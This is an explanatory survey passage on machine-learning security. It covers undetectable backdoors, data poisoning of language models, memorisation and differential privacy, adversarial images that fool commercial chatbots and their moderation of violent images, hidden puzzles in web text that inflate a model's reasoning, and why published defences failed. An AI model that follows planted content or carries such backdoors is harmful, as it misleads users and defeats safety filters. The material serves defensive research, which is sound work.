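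| Models covered | Any classifier | One hidden layer of cosine units | One hidden layer of ReLU units |
| Hidden from | Queries | Queries and inspection of parameters | Queries and inspection of parameters |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Short vectors in arbitrary lattices are hard to find | Planted cliques are hard to detect |
| Can an observer copy it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Survives further training? | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

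Anyone who sees an input before and after activation can copy a white-box backdoor, because activation just adds the key to the input and subtracting one version from the other recovers it. A more serious limitation is that nobody has proved these backdoors would survive the training of modern image and language models, whose developers start from random parameters but then train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the white-box result as a proof of concept, but they also conclude that buyers must assume any classifier from an untrusted source may contain a backdoor. The proof fully supports that conclusion for inspectors limited to queries, but the conclusion remains a conjecture for inspectors who have the parameters of a large modern network.

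### Whether the lattice results of November 2026 matter

A theorem that depends on a cryptographic assumption fails if someone breaks the assumption. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published results on lattice problems, including a quantum algorithm that solves some of them much faster than expected. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, reviewed the results in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

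The algorithm attacks module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes encryption more efficient. The Fourier-feature backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices with no special structure, so the attack does not appear to affect it. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices using ordinary or quantum computers, and CIRG judged that other results in the collection strengthen the case for the security of unstructured lattices. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, a German trade report, mentions separate attacks for ordinary computers that are slightly faster than exponential, but these also target structured lattices.

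The signature backdoor is even safer, because a supplier can build it from almost any signature scheme. A supplier who chose one based on module lattices would face little risk at present. According to IT-Administrator, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the current US standards. Vaikuntanathan, who helped design the backdoors, called the attack "very, very theoretical" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The planted clique problem does not involve lattices.

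### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it, for example with randomised smoothing, described earlier. Its guarantee holds for any underlying classifier, even a malicious one, because the method combines the classifier's answers for many noisy copies of the input. The noise also scrambles a signature. But the buyer has to guess how large the attacker's changes will be, and a supplier who knows the noise level can plan for larger changes or encode the signature so that it survives some noise. Adding more noise reduces accuracy.

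*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that buyers can sometimes remove a backdoor completely without detecting it. Its methods need only to query the model, and they rely on patterns in the right answers, which the attacker cannot change. They use random self-reducibility, a property that allows the answer for one input to be worked out from the answers for random inputs.

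For example, suppose the right answer is given by a linear function f, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. Suppose also that the inputs are whole numbers that wrap round after some maximum, as on a clock. If r is random, then x + r and r are each completely random too, even when an attacker chose x. Now suppose the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, including all those that activate the backdoor. The buyer runs the model on x + r and r instead of x, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this with three random values of r and taking the majority result cuts the error to about 0.1%, for every x.

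The defence works only if the right answers follow a pattern like this and the buyer knows the pattern. Nobody knows of one for deciding whether a photograph shows a cat. The result disproves the claim that undetectable backdoors can never be removed, but it does not give buyers of image or language models a working defence. Practical searches for backdoors carry no such guarantee, but they are still useful against attackers who use cruder methods.

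### How damage grows with the share of poisoned data

An attacker without access to the training program may still be able to influence the data. Statisticians describe this with a contamination model. If clean examples come from a distribution P and the attacker's examples from a distribution Q, then training draws from

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

Here ε is the share of poisoned data, not the size of a change to an input. With ε = 0.01, one example in a hundred comes from the attacker.

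When a model estimates an average using squared-error loss, the damage from poisoning can grow with the square of the poisoned fraction ε. Suppose the true average is 0 and every poisoned example equals 10. Poisoning 1% of the data moves the estimate to 0.1 and adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the loss on clean data. Poisoning 2% doubles the shift to 0.2 but quadruples the added loss to 0.04.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, proved that this holds for a wide range of models. At the best parameters for clean data, the loss has zero slope in every direction, like the bottom of a bowl, and a small step away raises it in proportion to the square of the step. If the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction, a small share ε of poisoned data moves the parameters a distance proportional to ε, so the damage is normally proportional to ε². Stopping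 training early can add a term proportional to ε itself. Neither case gives a fractional power such as ε^1.5.

Their experiments did give fractional powers. The researchers trained language models with between 135 million and 1.29 billion parameters on web text, adding different amounts of poison. Each poisoned document was a short chat in which the user's message contained one unusual character repeated ten times, and the reply was either random gibberish or a French translation of an English text. For each poisoned model, the researchers trained a matching clean one and compared the two models' perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely options. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed Cεᵃ, with a fractional exponent a that varied with the size of the model and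 the length of training.

The exponent matters most when there is little poison. Reducing the share of poison a hundredfold reduces the damage ten-thousandfold if a = 2, but would reduce it only about 250-fold if a were 1.2. In that case, removing most of the poison from a dataset would help much less than the smooth theory predicts.

Halder and colleagues explain the fractional power by heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but not negligible. In their solvable model, the probability that a clean value exceeds u falls off as u^−q, so a smaller q means a heavier tail. If the learner accepted every extreme value, a small amount of poisoned data would greatly change what it learns, so it clips values at a cutoff τ. Clipping also discards genuine information, and a higher cutoff preserves more of it but gives the poisoned data more influence.

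With plenty of data, and ignoring constants, clipping causes an error of τ^−(q−1) and the poison causes an error of ετ. The damage is the square of their sum. Take q = 2 and ε = 1%. The best cutoff is τ = 10, where both errors are 0.1 and the damage is 0.2² = 0.04. When ε falls to 0.01%, the best cutoff rises to 100, both errors fall to 0.01 and the damage falls to 0.0004. A hundredfold reduction in poison reduces the damage only a hundredfold, so a = 1. In general, a = 2 − 2/q, which approaches 2 as the tail gets lighter.

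When clean data are scarce compared with the number of parameters, some parameters depend on only a handful of clean examples, and a single poisoned example can overwhelm them. The exponent then becomes q/(q + 2), which is 0.5 when q = 2, so reducing the poison a hundredfold reduces the damage only tenfold. Simulations of the solvable model matched both formulas.

The link to real language models is less certain. Halder and colleagues argue that the length of training acts as the cutoff. Training quickly settles the parameters that strongly affect the loss. It takes much longer to settle those that affect it weakly, and a little poison can shift these a lot. Measurements on one model with 168 million parameters fit the heavy tail the argument needs. The argument also assumes that training stops at about the point where the two errors balance, which they did not verify. They warn that the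 power law may not hold for very small shares of poison.

They also measured general quality, not whether an attacker could control the model. The signature backdoor gives an attacker full control without any noticeable loss of accuracy. In poisoning experiments on language models, planting a backdoor has taken a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data. A developer who sees no rise in perplexity therefore cannot conclude that the data are free of backdoors.

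### Why accuracy can require memorisation

Rare examples also explain why models store individual items from their training data. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman said that a training method memorises an example's label if the model gets the example right after training on it, but probably would not have done so otherwise. If the model has a 95% chance of getting the example right after training on it and a 30% chance otherwise, the difference of 65 percentage points measures how strongly the method memorises the label.

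Feldman argued that memorisation, which can look like a sign that a model has stored noise instead of learning a rule, may be necessary for high accuracy when data have a long tail. In such data, many kinds of example are each rare but together make up a large share of the whole. Photographs of animals are like this, with a few common species and many that rarely appear.

Suppose half of all photographs show common species and the other half are spread evenly over 5,000 rare ones, so each rare species makes up one photograph in 10,000. The task is to assign each species to one of ten groups, and knowing the group of one rare species does not help predict the group of another. In a training set of 10,000 photographs, each rare species has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once. About 1,840 rare species will appear exactly once, and together they account for 18.4% of future photographs.

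A model that stores the label of each single photograph can classify those species correctly in future, provided it recognises them. A model that does not rely on single examples can only guess and is right a tenth of the time, so it loses 18.4% × 0.9 ≈ 16.6 percentage points of accuracy. Feldman's theorem generalises this calculation by showing that each single example a model fails to fit raises its expected error by the likely frequency of that example's kind.

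The result depends on that frequency. If the single photographs showed cases that occur once in ten million, storing them would bring almost no benefit. A model cannot easily distinguish such cases from useful rare ones, because each appears only once in the training data. *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023), a survey, notes that models memorise both useful rare examples and mislabelled ones. An attacker who poisons the data can exploit this, since a model that has to learn from single examples of rare species will also learn from a single false one.

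Later work extends the argument but does not settle how widely it applies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a second proof, based on information theory, that near-optimal accuracy can require storing single examples, but says it is unclear whether these artificial settings resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare items can also help a model handle new combinations of them. Feldman's theorem is about labels and does not show that a language model has to store whole passages word for word, although researchers have recovered such passages from real models.

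### Differential privacy

The limit that differential privacy puts on leaks about any one record applies to the training method, which must involve some randomness. Let S and S′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record, and let M be the training method. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible models,

Pr[M(S) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) is in O].

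The inequality must also hold with S and S′ swapped. ε measures the possible loss of privacy, and smaller values give more protection. Developers usually meet the condition by limiting how far any one record can move the parameters at each step of training, then adding random noise to the result.

The definition limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a hospital used a certain patient's record to train a model, which is odds of 1 to 1. Seeing the model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, they rise to at most 2.718 to 1, or a probability of 2.718/3.718 ≈ 73%. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 52.5%. With ε = 8, it is 99.97%, which is hardly any protection. Unlike the backdoor theorems, this result does not depend on a cryptographic assumption, so it holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

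The same inequality limits poisoning. If an outcome that the attacker wants has a 1% chance under clean training, adding one record can raise that chance to at most 2.7% when ε = 1. Each additional record multiplies the limit by e, so the protection weakens quickly. With five records, the limit is 148 times the original 1%, which exceeds 100%, so the inequality no longer restricts the outcome's probability.

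Differential privacy conflicts with the memorisation that Feldman showed to be useful. In the example of the rare species, a model trained without any photographs of a species assigns it to the right group 10% of the time. Under differential privacy with ε = 1, adding one photograph of the species to the training data can raise that to at most 27%. The model therefore loses at least 73 percentage points of accuracy on species that appear once, or about 13 points over all photographs. The loss is concentrated in rare cases, which in medical data may be patients with unusual illnesses.

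The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. Suppose the company from the earlier example trains its spam filter on its own mail with ε = 1 for each message, and the secret project name "Heron" appears in 500 messages. Removing any one of them would hardly change the filter, so the filter can satisfy the definition and still reveal the name.

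## Experiments that alter the input

The proofs don't explain why trained networks are much more sensitive to small changes in their input than they have to be. Researchers look for the reason by attacking real networks, which takes only a short calculation. A similar calculation now works on commercial chatbots whose parameters the attacker has never seen.

### How to compute an adversarial example

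The attacker starts with an image x, its right label y and a budget ε, then looks for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise loss(h(x + δ), y), with every coordinate of δ between −ε and ε.

The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step, moving every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

In the best-known example, from 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed each input value by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The new image looked the same to people, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The added pattern looked like coloured static, and the network labelled that pattern alone "nematode" with only 8.2% confidence.

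One large step works well only if the gradient keeps pointing the same way. Most attacks now take many small steps, recalculate the gradient after each one, and return any value that exceeds the budget to the limit. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. A pixel with a starting brightness of 120 ends at 136 if every step brightens it. If the gradient reverses after six steps, the pixel rises by 9.6, falls by 6.4 and ends at 123.2, whereas a single large step would have left it at 136.

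Wang and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs to attack ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and then tested the altered images on other networks. The table shows the share that each network mislabelled.

| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
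| Ten steps with momentum and variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |

Ten plain gradient steps nearly always fool ResNet-50, but the resulting change fools other networks less often than a change made in one step, probably because it is fitted to the quirks of ResNet-50. Momentum keeps part of the direction from earlier steps, and variance tuning uses gradients at nearby images. Both make the change less specific to one network, but it still fools the vision transformer much less often, as that network has a very different design from ResNet-50.

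An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the right one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces that causing a chosen error needs only slightly larger changes to the input than causing any error. Attacks on physical objects, such as stickers on road signs, usually limit the area that changes rather than how much it changes.

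### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues reported that standard image collections contain non-robust features, which are useful but easily reversed patterns. To test whether adversarial examples exploit these features, they trained a network on images whose labels looked wrong.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The researchers picked a random class for each photograph, altered the photograph very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. A photograph that anyone would recognise as a dog might now carry the label "ship". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It got 63% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.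 The visible content of the training images had no connection with the labels, so the network must have learned from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also applied to unaltered photographs.

In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so every dog was labelled a frog, for example. A network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs frogs and get nearly everything wrong, but the new network still got 44% right. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept only the features a robust network relied on. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some robustness, even though the training included no attacks.

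These experiments are unusually strong evidence because they change the supposed cause in real networks and measure the effect. They show that many adversarial changes contain useful patterns, but some may not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a class of "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of parameters without adding or removing any feature of the data. These bugs are of little use to an attacker who needs an attack built on one network to work on another, because the second network is unlikely to share the blind spot.

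*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical images also contain useful non-robust features, which look like noise when isolated. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test photographs that robust networks classify better than standard ones do. Non-robust features in these photographs mislead the standard network even though no attacker has altered them.

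### Features that share space

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores what it has learned. If a layer represents each feature, such as fur or a curved edge, as a direction in the space of its units' values, then a layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But most features are absent from most images, so the network can represent more features by letting their directions overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition.

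The overlaps cause interference. Suppose the direction for "fur" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 40 other directions, and the network ignores any fur reading below 0.15. If an ordinary image fully activates one of the 40, it produces a false fur reading of 0.1, which is ignored. An attacker who raises all 40 by 0.05 adds 40 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the fur reading, and the network detects fur that is not there. The small effects add up much as they do in the linear argument.

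Gorton and Lewis tested whether models are easier to attack when they use superposition, which means representing more features than they have units. Their toy models compress 100 features into 20 units and then try to recover all 100. The models represent more features when each appears less often, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features appeared. Across 30 models, an attack that changed the input by 10% of its average length generally did more damage where there was more superposition. The exception was a dip in vulnerability when models arranged features in opposite pairs.

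They also tested the reverse, whether making models more robust reduces superposition. They trained new toy models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, which made the models more robust and reduced superposition. When they compared two models, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

In real networks, nobody knows the full list of features, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure. They took versions of ResNet18, a small image network, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. For each, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a layer's values using a few features at a time. The approximation was more accurate for the more robust networks, as expected if those networks pack in fewer features. Attacked images also activated more features than clean ones. In the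 last stage of the network, a many-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, whereas a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

They could not reduce superposition in a real network to see whether the network became more robust, which is the test their explanation needs most. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reaches a similarly limited conclusion from simplified models: superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but other weaknesses could do so too. Researchers who study individual neurons also disagree about how much superposition real networks contain.

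Superposition and non-robust features can both help explain why altered inputs fool a network. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the new network learned something useful from the mislabelled images because the alterations activated overlapping combinations of real features.

### How much of the image space a concept fills

A third explanation starts from the set of all images that a network confidently calls a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how many dimensions this set occupies. They started with random static and followed the gradient until the network was over 90% confident that it was seeing a cat, then repeated this many times. From the resulting images they computed

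dimension = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances),

where each variance measures how far the images spread in one of a set of perpendicular directions. Three equal variances give a dimension of 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66 ≈ 1.5, because most of the spread is in one direction.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each of which is one dimension of the input space. The images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to a class filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of the class filled about 10. For CLIP, a network that matches images with text, the 224×224-pixel images it matched with "a photo of a bedroom" filled over 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. So did the images it matched with a string of random letters. If a concept fills nearly the whole space, every image is close to it, so an attacker needs to make only a small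 change to an image to reach it.

Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have concepts with fewer dimensions, and found this across 18 networks. In the most robust networks, the dimension fell to around 250, still far above that of photographs. A few classes in these networks had only about 80 to 140 dimensions, and for these classes the search from random static sometimes produced a recognisable horse, dog or deer. Images from the other classes nearly always looked like noise.

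The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two measurements are not independent. In a fragile network, the search from random static reaches high confidence after changing the image very little, so the final images are still mostly static, which varies in every dimension. The method will therefore tend to give a high dimension whenever a network is easy to attack, whatever the cause. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people still recognise a cat in a photograph with visible noise, so the set of images they would call a cat has more dimensions than a collection of clean photographs.

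The measurements do fit Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's suggestion that training leaves a network's answers uncontrolled away from real images.

### Attacks on current commercial models

Vision-language models, which are chatbots that accept pictures, pass each picture through an encoder that turns it into a list of numbers representing its content. Anyone can download encoders of this kind, including versions of CLIP. An attacker can alter a source image until several open encoders give it nearly the same numbers as a chosen target image. If a commercial model has learned similar patterns, it will describe the target image, while people still see the source image.

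*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with four open CLIP encoders. The attack ran for 300 steps and changed each colour value by at most 16 out of 255, twice the limit common in tests on small images. An earlier method compared one random crop of the source with one random crop of the target at each step. Zhao and colleagues found that its gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions from one step to the next, even when the crops overlapped heavily. The encoders divide a picture into fixed tiles, so a shift of a few pixels changes the content of every tile. Averaging the gradient over ten crops gave a steadier direction, and using two extra images similar to the target also helped.

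The attack succeeded on 60% of 100 image pairs with GPT-6 Astra, 61% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The earlier method had reached 40%, 40% and 85%. On a set of 1,000 pairs, the new method succeeded on 53% with GPT-6 Astra and 52% with GPT-6.1 Sol.

The chatbot described the altered image, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored how well the description matched the target. Zhao and colleagues counted a score above 0.3 as a success, which allows a loose match. When they required the description to match every human-written keyword for the target, the success rates fell to 20%, 16% and 48%. The attack therefore often changes the chatbot's description, but much less often gives the attacker control over the details.

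Attacks also succeeded less often when the budget was smaller. On three GPT-6 models, the success rate was between 44% and 51% at a budget of 8 out of 255, and at most 20% at a budget of 4. On Grok 4.7, it was 57% even at 4. People who knew that some images had been altered picked out 42% of the altered ones at a budget of 16 and 27% at a budget of 8. They rarely mistook an original for an altered image, so the larger changes are often, but not always, invisible.

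In September 2026, Nie, Zhang and colleagues published a different method in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. It matches the altered image to both the target image and a description of the target, and it uses several of each encoder's late layers instead of only the last. They chose these layers because, in comparisons with two open vision-language models, encoders often resembled each other most closely before the final layer.

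| | Zhao and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Open encoders | 4 | 3 |
| Score needed for success | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 |
| Results | GPT-6 Astra 60%; GPT-6.1 Sol 61%; Claude Sonnet 5.5 97% | GPT-5.4 77%; Claude 4.6 82%; average of ten commercial models 77% |

The second method's higher success rates on GPT models do not by themselves show that it is better, because it was tested on older models, although its stricter threshold would have lowered its rates. Nie and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their own test, using both methods to attack GPT-5.4 under the same threshold. Their method succeeded 77% of the time, and Zhao and colleagues' method succeeded 47% of the time.

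Letting the model reason for longer did not reliably protect it. The success rate of Nie and colleagues' attack on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with a high level of reasoning. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI's older o3 model mentioned strange marks in some images but still described the target. The encoder distorts the picture before the reasoning begins.

An attack of this kind can harm people who never use the chatbot, because some websites could use such models to block violent or sexual images. Nie and colleagues tested whether altered images would get past the models. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% after it. Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models sometimes described a violent scene as people walking near a wall or as a decorated kitchen.

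### Adversarial training and its cost

The most successful defence is to train on attacked images. At each step, the developer computes adversarial examples for the current network and then adjusts the parameters so that the network labels them correctly. In symbols, the developer looks for parameters θ that

minimise the average, over training examples, of [the largest loss(h_θ(x + δ), y) within the budget].

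Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation as standard training, because each image needs ten gradient calculations for the attack before the one that updates the parameters. It also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images, a drop that *Ignition Phase* (2025) describes as common. If superposition is a main cause of vulnerability, part of this loss may be unavoidable, because a robust network would have to store fewer features in the same number of units.

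Researchers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly whatever change an attacker makes within the budget. The usual test is CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The strongest network that Yang and colleagues tested in 2020 reached 52.3%. A network that other researchers built in 2023 reached 71.07% in a comparison by Salvatore and colleagues. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the figure to about 74% with a larger network and more artificial training images.

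The test itself may explain some of the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would score only about 90%, because a change of 8/255 sometimes makes the object in such a small picture unrecognizable. Even so, after a decade of work, attacks still succeed on about a quarter of the images in one of the field's simplest tests. Training against one kind of change also gives less protection against others, such as larger changes or rotations.

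### Why many published defences failed

Researchers cannot test every permitted change to an image, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors. Many defences seemed effective because their designers tested them with attacks that the defences happened to disrupt.

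Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying an image. Raising a pixel from 114 to 115 has no effect, because both round to 112. The gradient is therefore zero, and an ordinary attack that follows it leaves the image unchanged. But an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 can raise this one to 122, which rounds to 128. Images that cause errors still exist within that limit, but the gradient no longer helps find them. An attacker who knows about the rounding computes the gradient as if there were none, then checks the altered image with the rounding in place. If a defence adds random noise instead, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

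An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used such attacks to examine nine new defences. Seven depended on making gradients useless, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more. By then designers knew they should test adaptively, and most had tried, but they had not adapted their attacks well enough.

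The same caution applies to defences for chatbots. Zhao and colleagues tested several on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. Compressing the altered images as JPEG files barely helped with GPT-4o, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Another defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove it. At a strong setting, it cut the success rate to between 6% and 8% on the three models, but the generator nearly redraws the picture. These low figures are not a reliable measure of protection, because an attacker who accounted for the cleaning step when computing the alterations might do better.

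### Whether language models make progress harder to measure

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it has become harder to tell from research on attacks whether defences are improving. They point out that researchers have not solved the simple problem of small changes to images, yet have moved on to language models, where the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

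An attack on an image classifier must cause a wrong label while changing the image by no more than a fixed amount. Attacks on chatbots are harder to define, because the attacker may use any text and may seek any "harmful" output, which has no formal definition. For example, a request to repeat a harmful sentence produces harmful text but reveals nothing new about the model, so it is unclear whether the request counts as an attack.

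The worst input is also harder to find for text than for images, because a pixel can be shifted slightly in the direction of the gradient, while a word can only be replaced with another word. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used gradients to suggest replacements in a string added to the end of a request, aiming to make the reply begin with a phrase of agreement. This worked on some models, but the resulting strings were gibberish, and Rando and colleagues say that people still find stronger attacks by hand, for example through role-play or long conversations. A defender who cannot compute the worst attack cannot train a model against it or show that a defence withstands it.

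Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Some judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even if the reply is useless. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same attacks the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so a later team may be unable to repeat a test.

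The budgets in the image attacks on commercial models are as exact as those in the older work, but the two teams define success differently. One counts any score above 0.3 and the other requires more than 0.5, so a reader cannot tell from the two headline figures which attack is stronger.

Rando and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that the field has finally taken on real security problems instead of artificial ones, and that this justifies the loss of neat measurements. They accept that demonstrations of real harm are valuable even without exact definitions, but want researchers who aim at scientific understanding to choose smaller problems that they can define. Another opposing view is that chatbots are easier to protect than classifiers, because a chatbot should not give instructions for explosives in any context, whereas a classifier has to decide when "cat" is the right answer.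 They reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions.

Some developers argue that several imperfect safeguards together are enough. Rando and colleagues agree that layers of filters protect users, but warn that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. Others say that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the best attacks.

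Their case is strongest on measurement, where published results show the problems they describe. The claim in their subtitle, that the field is "not making any progress", is stronger than this evidence supports. A defence that stops most casual attackers is useful even if an expert can still get through, and the field could be making progress that is hard to measure.

### Inputs that waste computation

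An attacker can also choose inputs that the system still answers correctly but only after much more computation. This is an availability attack, because a few such inputs leave less capacity for other users.

Language models read text in pieces called tokens. A common word is often one token, but an odd string of characters can break into almost as many tokens as it has characters. A 100-character message might make 25 tokens in ordinary English and 100 if an attacker chooses characters that split into more tokens. Many models compare every token with every other, so the number of comparisons rises from 625 to 10,000, a factor of 16. The attacker can also look for inputs that lead to very long outputs, because every extra output token adds computation.

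In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues showed that inputs can be designed to make a model use more time and energy. They started with random inputs, measured how much time or energy each one took, kept those that took the most and combined them to make new ones. The method works without access to the model's parameters, because an outsider can time the replies. It increased language models' energy use by a factor of 10 to 200 and raised the response time of a Microsoft translation service from about a millisecond to as much as six seconds.

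Attackers can make models that write out their reasoning before answering reason for much longer than a question requires. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar, Roh and colleagues hid difficult but irrelevant puzzles in web text that a model would read while answering a question. The model worked through the puzzles and then usually answered the original question correctly, so the user saw nothing wrong. In the worst case, it wrote 46 times as much reasoning as usual.

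Operators can defend against inputs that make replies slow or long more easily than against inputs that cause a wrong label, because they can measure the time and length of every reply and set a limit. But a limit low enough to stop the attack may also cut off honest users with hard questions. If operators raise the limit to accommodate those users, an attacker can still force replies up to the limit every time.

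## Experiments that alter the training data

An attacker who alters the training data can plant a weakness in a model and choose what triggers it, while one who alters inputs has to find a weakness in the finished model. The signature backdoor required a dishonest supplier to build a check into the model, but ordinary training can produce a backdoor from examples alone.

The "zephyr" backdoor in the spam filter shows why a few examples may be enough. Suppose the word starts with a weight of 0, and the spammer's poison consists of copies of "free prize zephyr". With the same step size as before, 0.5, and the other weights held fixed, the first copy lowers the weight to −0.46. After seven copies, the message scores below zero and gets through. Ordinary mail does not contain the word, so it never pushes the weight back up, however much of it the filter trains on. But in a neural network, the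 response to a trigger depends on parameters that also serve other purposes, so ordinary data might gradually erase the link, and only experiments can show how quickly.

### Backdoors in image classifiers

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a network and then checks its accuracy. They added handwritten digits with one bright pixel in the corner to the training set and gave these digits a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The trained network gave that label to more than 99.9% of new digits with the pixel. Its error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so the customer's check would have found nothing wrong.

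They then planted a backdoor in a road-sign detector, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector misclassified between 90% and 94% of stop signs bearing a sticker as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, the detector classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. When the researchers retrained the last layers of a backdoored detector on clean pictures of Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. They also found groups of units that responded only to the trigger. When they multiplied the inputs to those units by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and to 68.3% on ordinary signs.

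Gu and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker, since the dishonest company could change anything about the training. The smallest share of poisoned digits they reported as successful was about 10%. Someone who can only post text on the web could not supply a tenth of a language model's training data.

### A near-constant number of documents

Pretraining is a language model's first training, on text mostly from the web. Post-training is the later training that turns the model into an assistant or agent. Fine-tuning is any further training on a small set of examples.

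Researchers used to describe pretraining attacks by the share of the data that the attacker controlled. If an attack needs a fixed share, growing datasets protect large models because the attacker has to write more documents. If it needs a fixed number of documents, a larger dataset gives no protection and offers the attacker more places to put them.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and trained every combination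 three times.

Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. This behaviour does little harm, but it is easy to measure in a model without post-training. The researchers gave each model 300 openings of unseen documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Gibberish is hard to predict, so its perplexity is high. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

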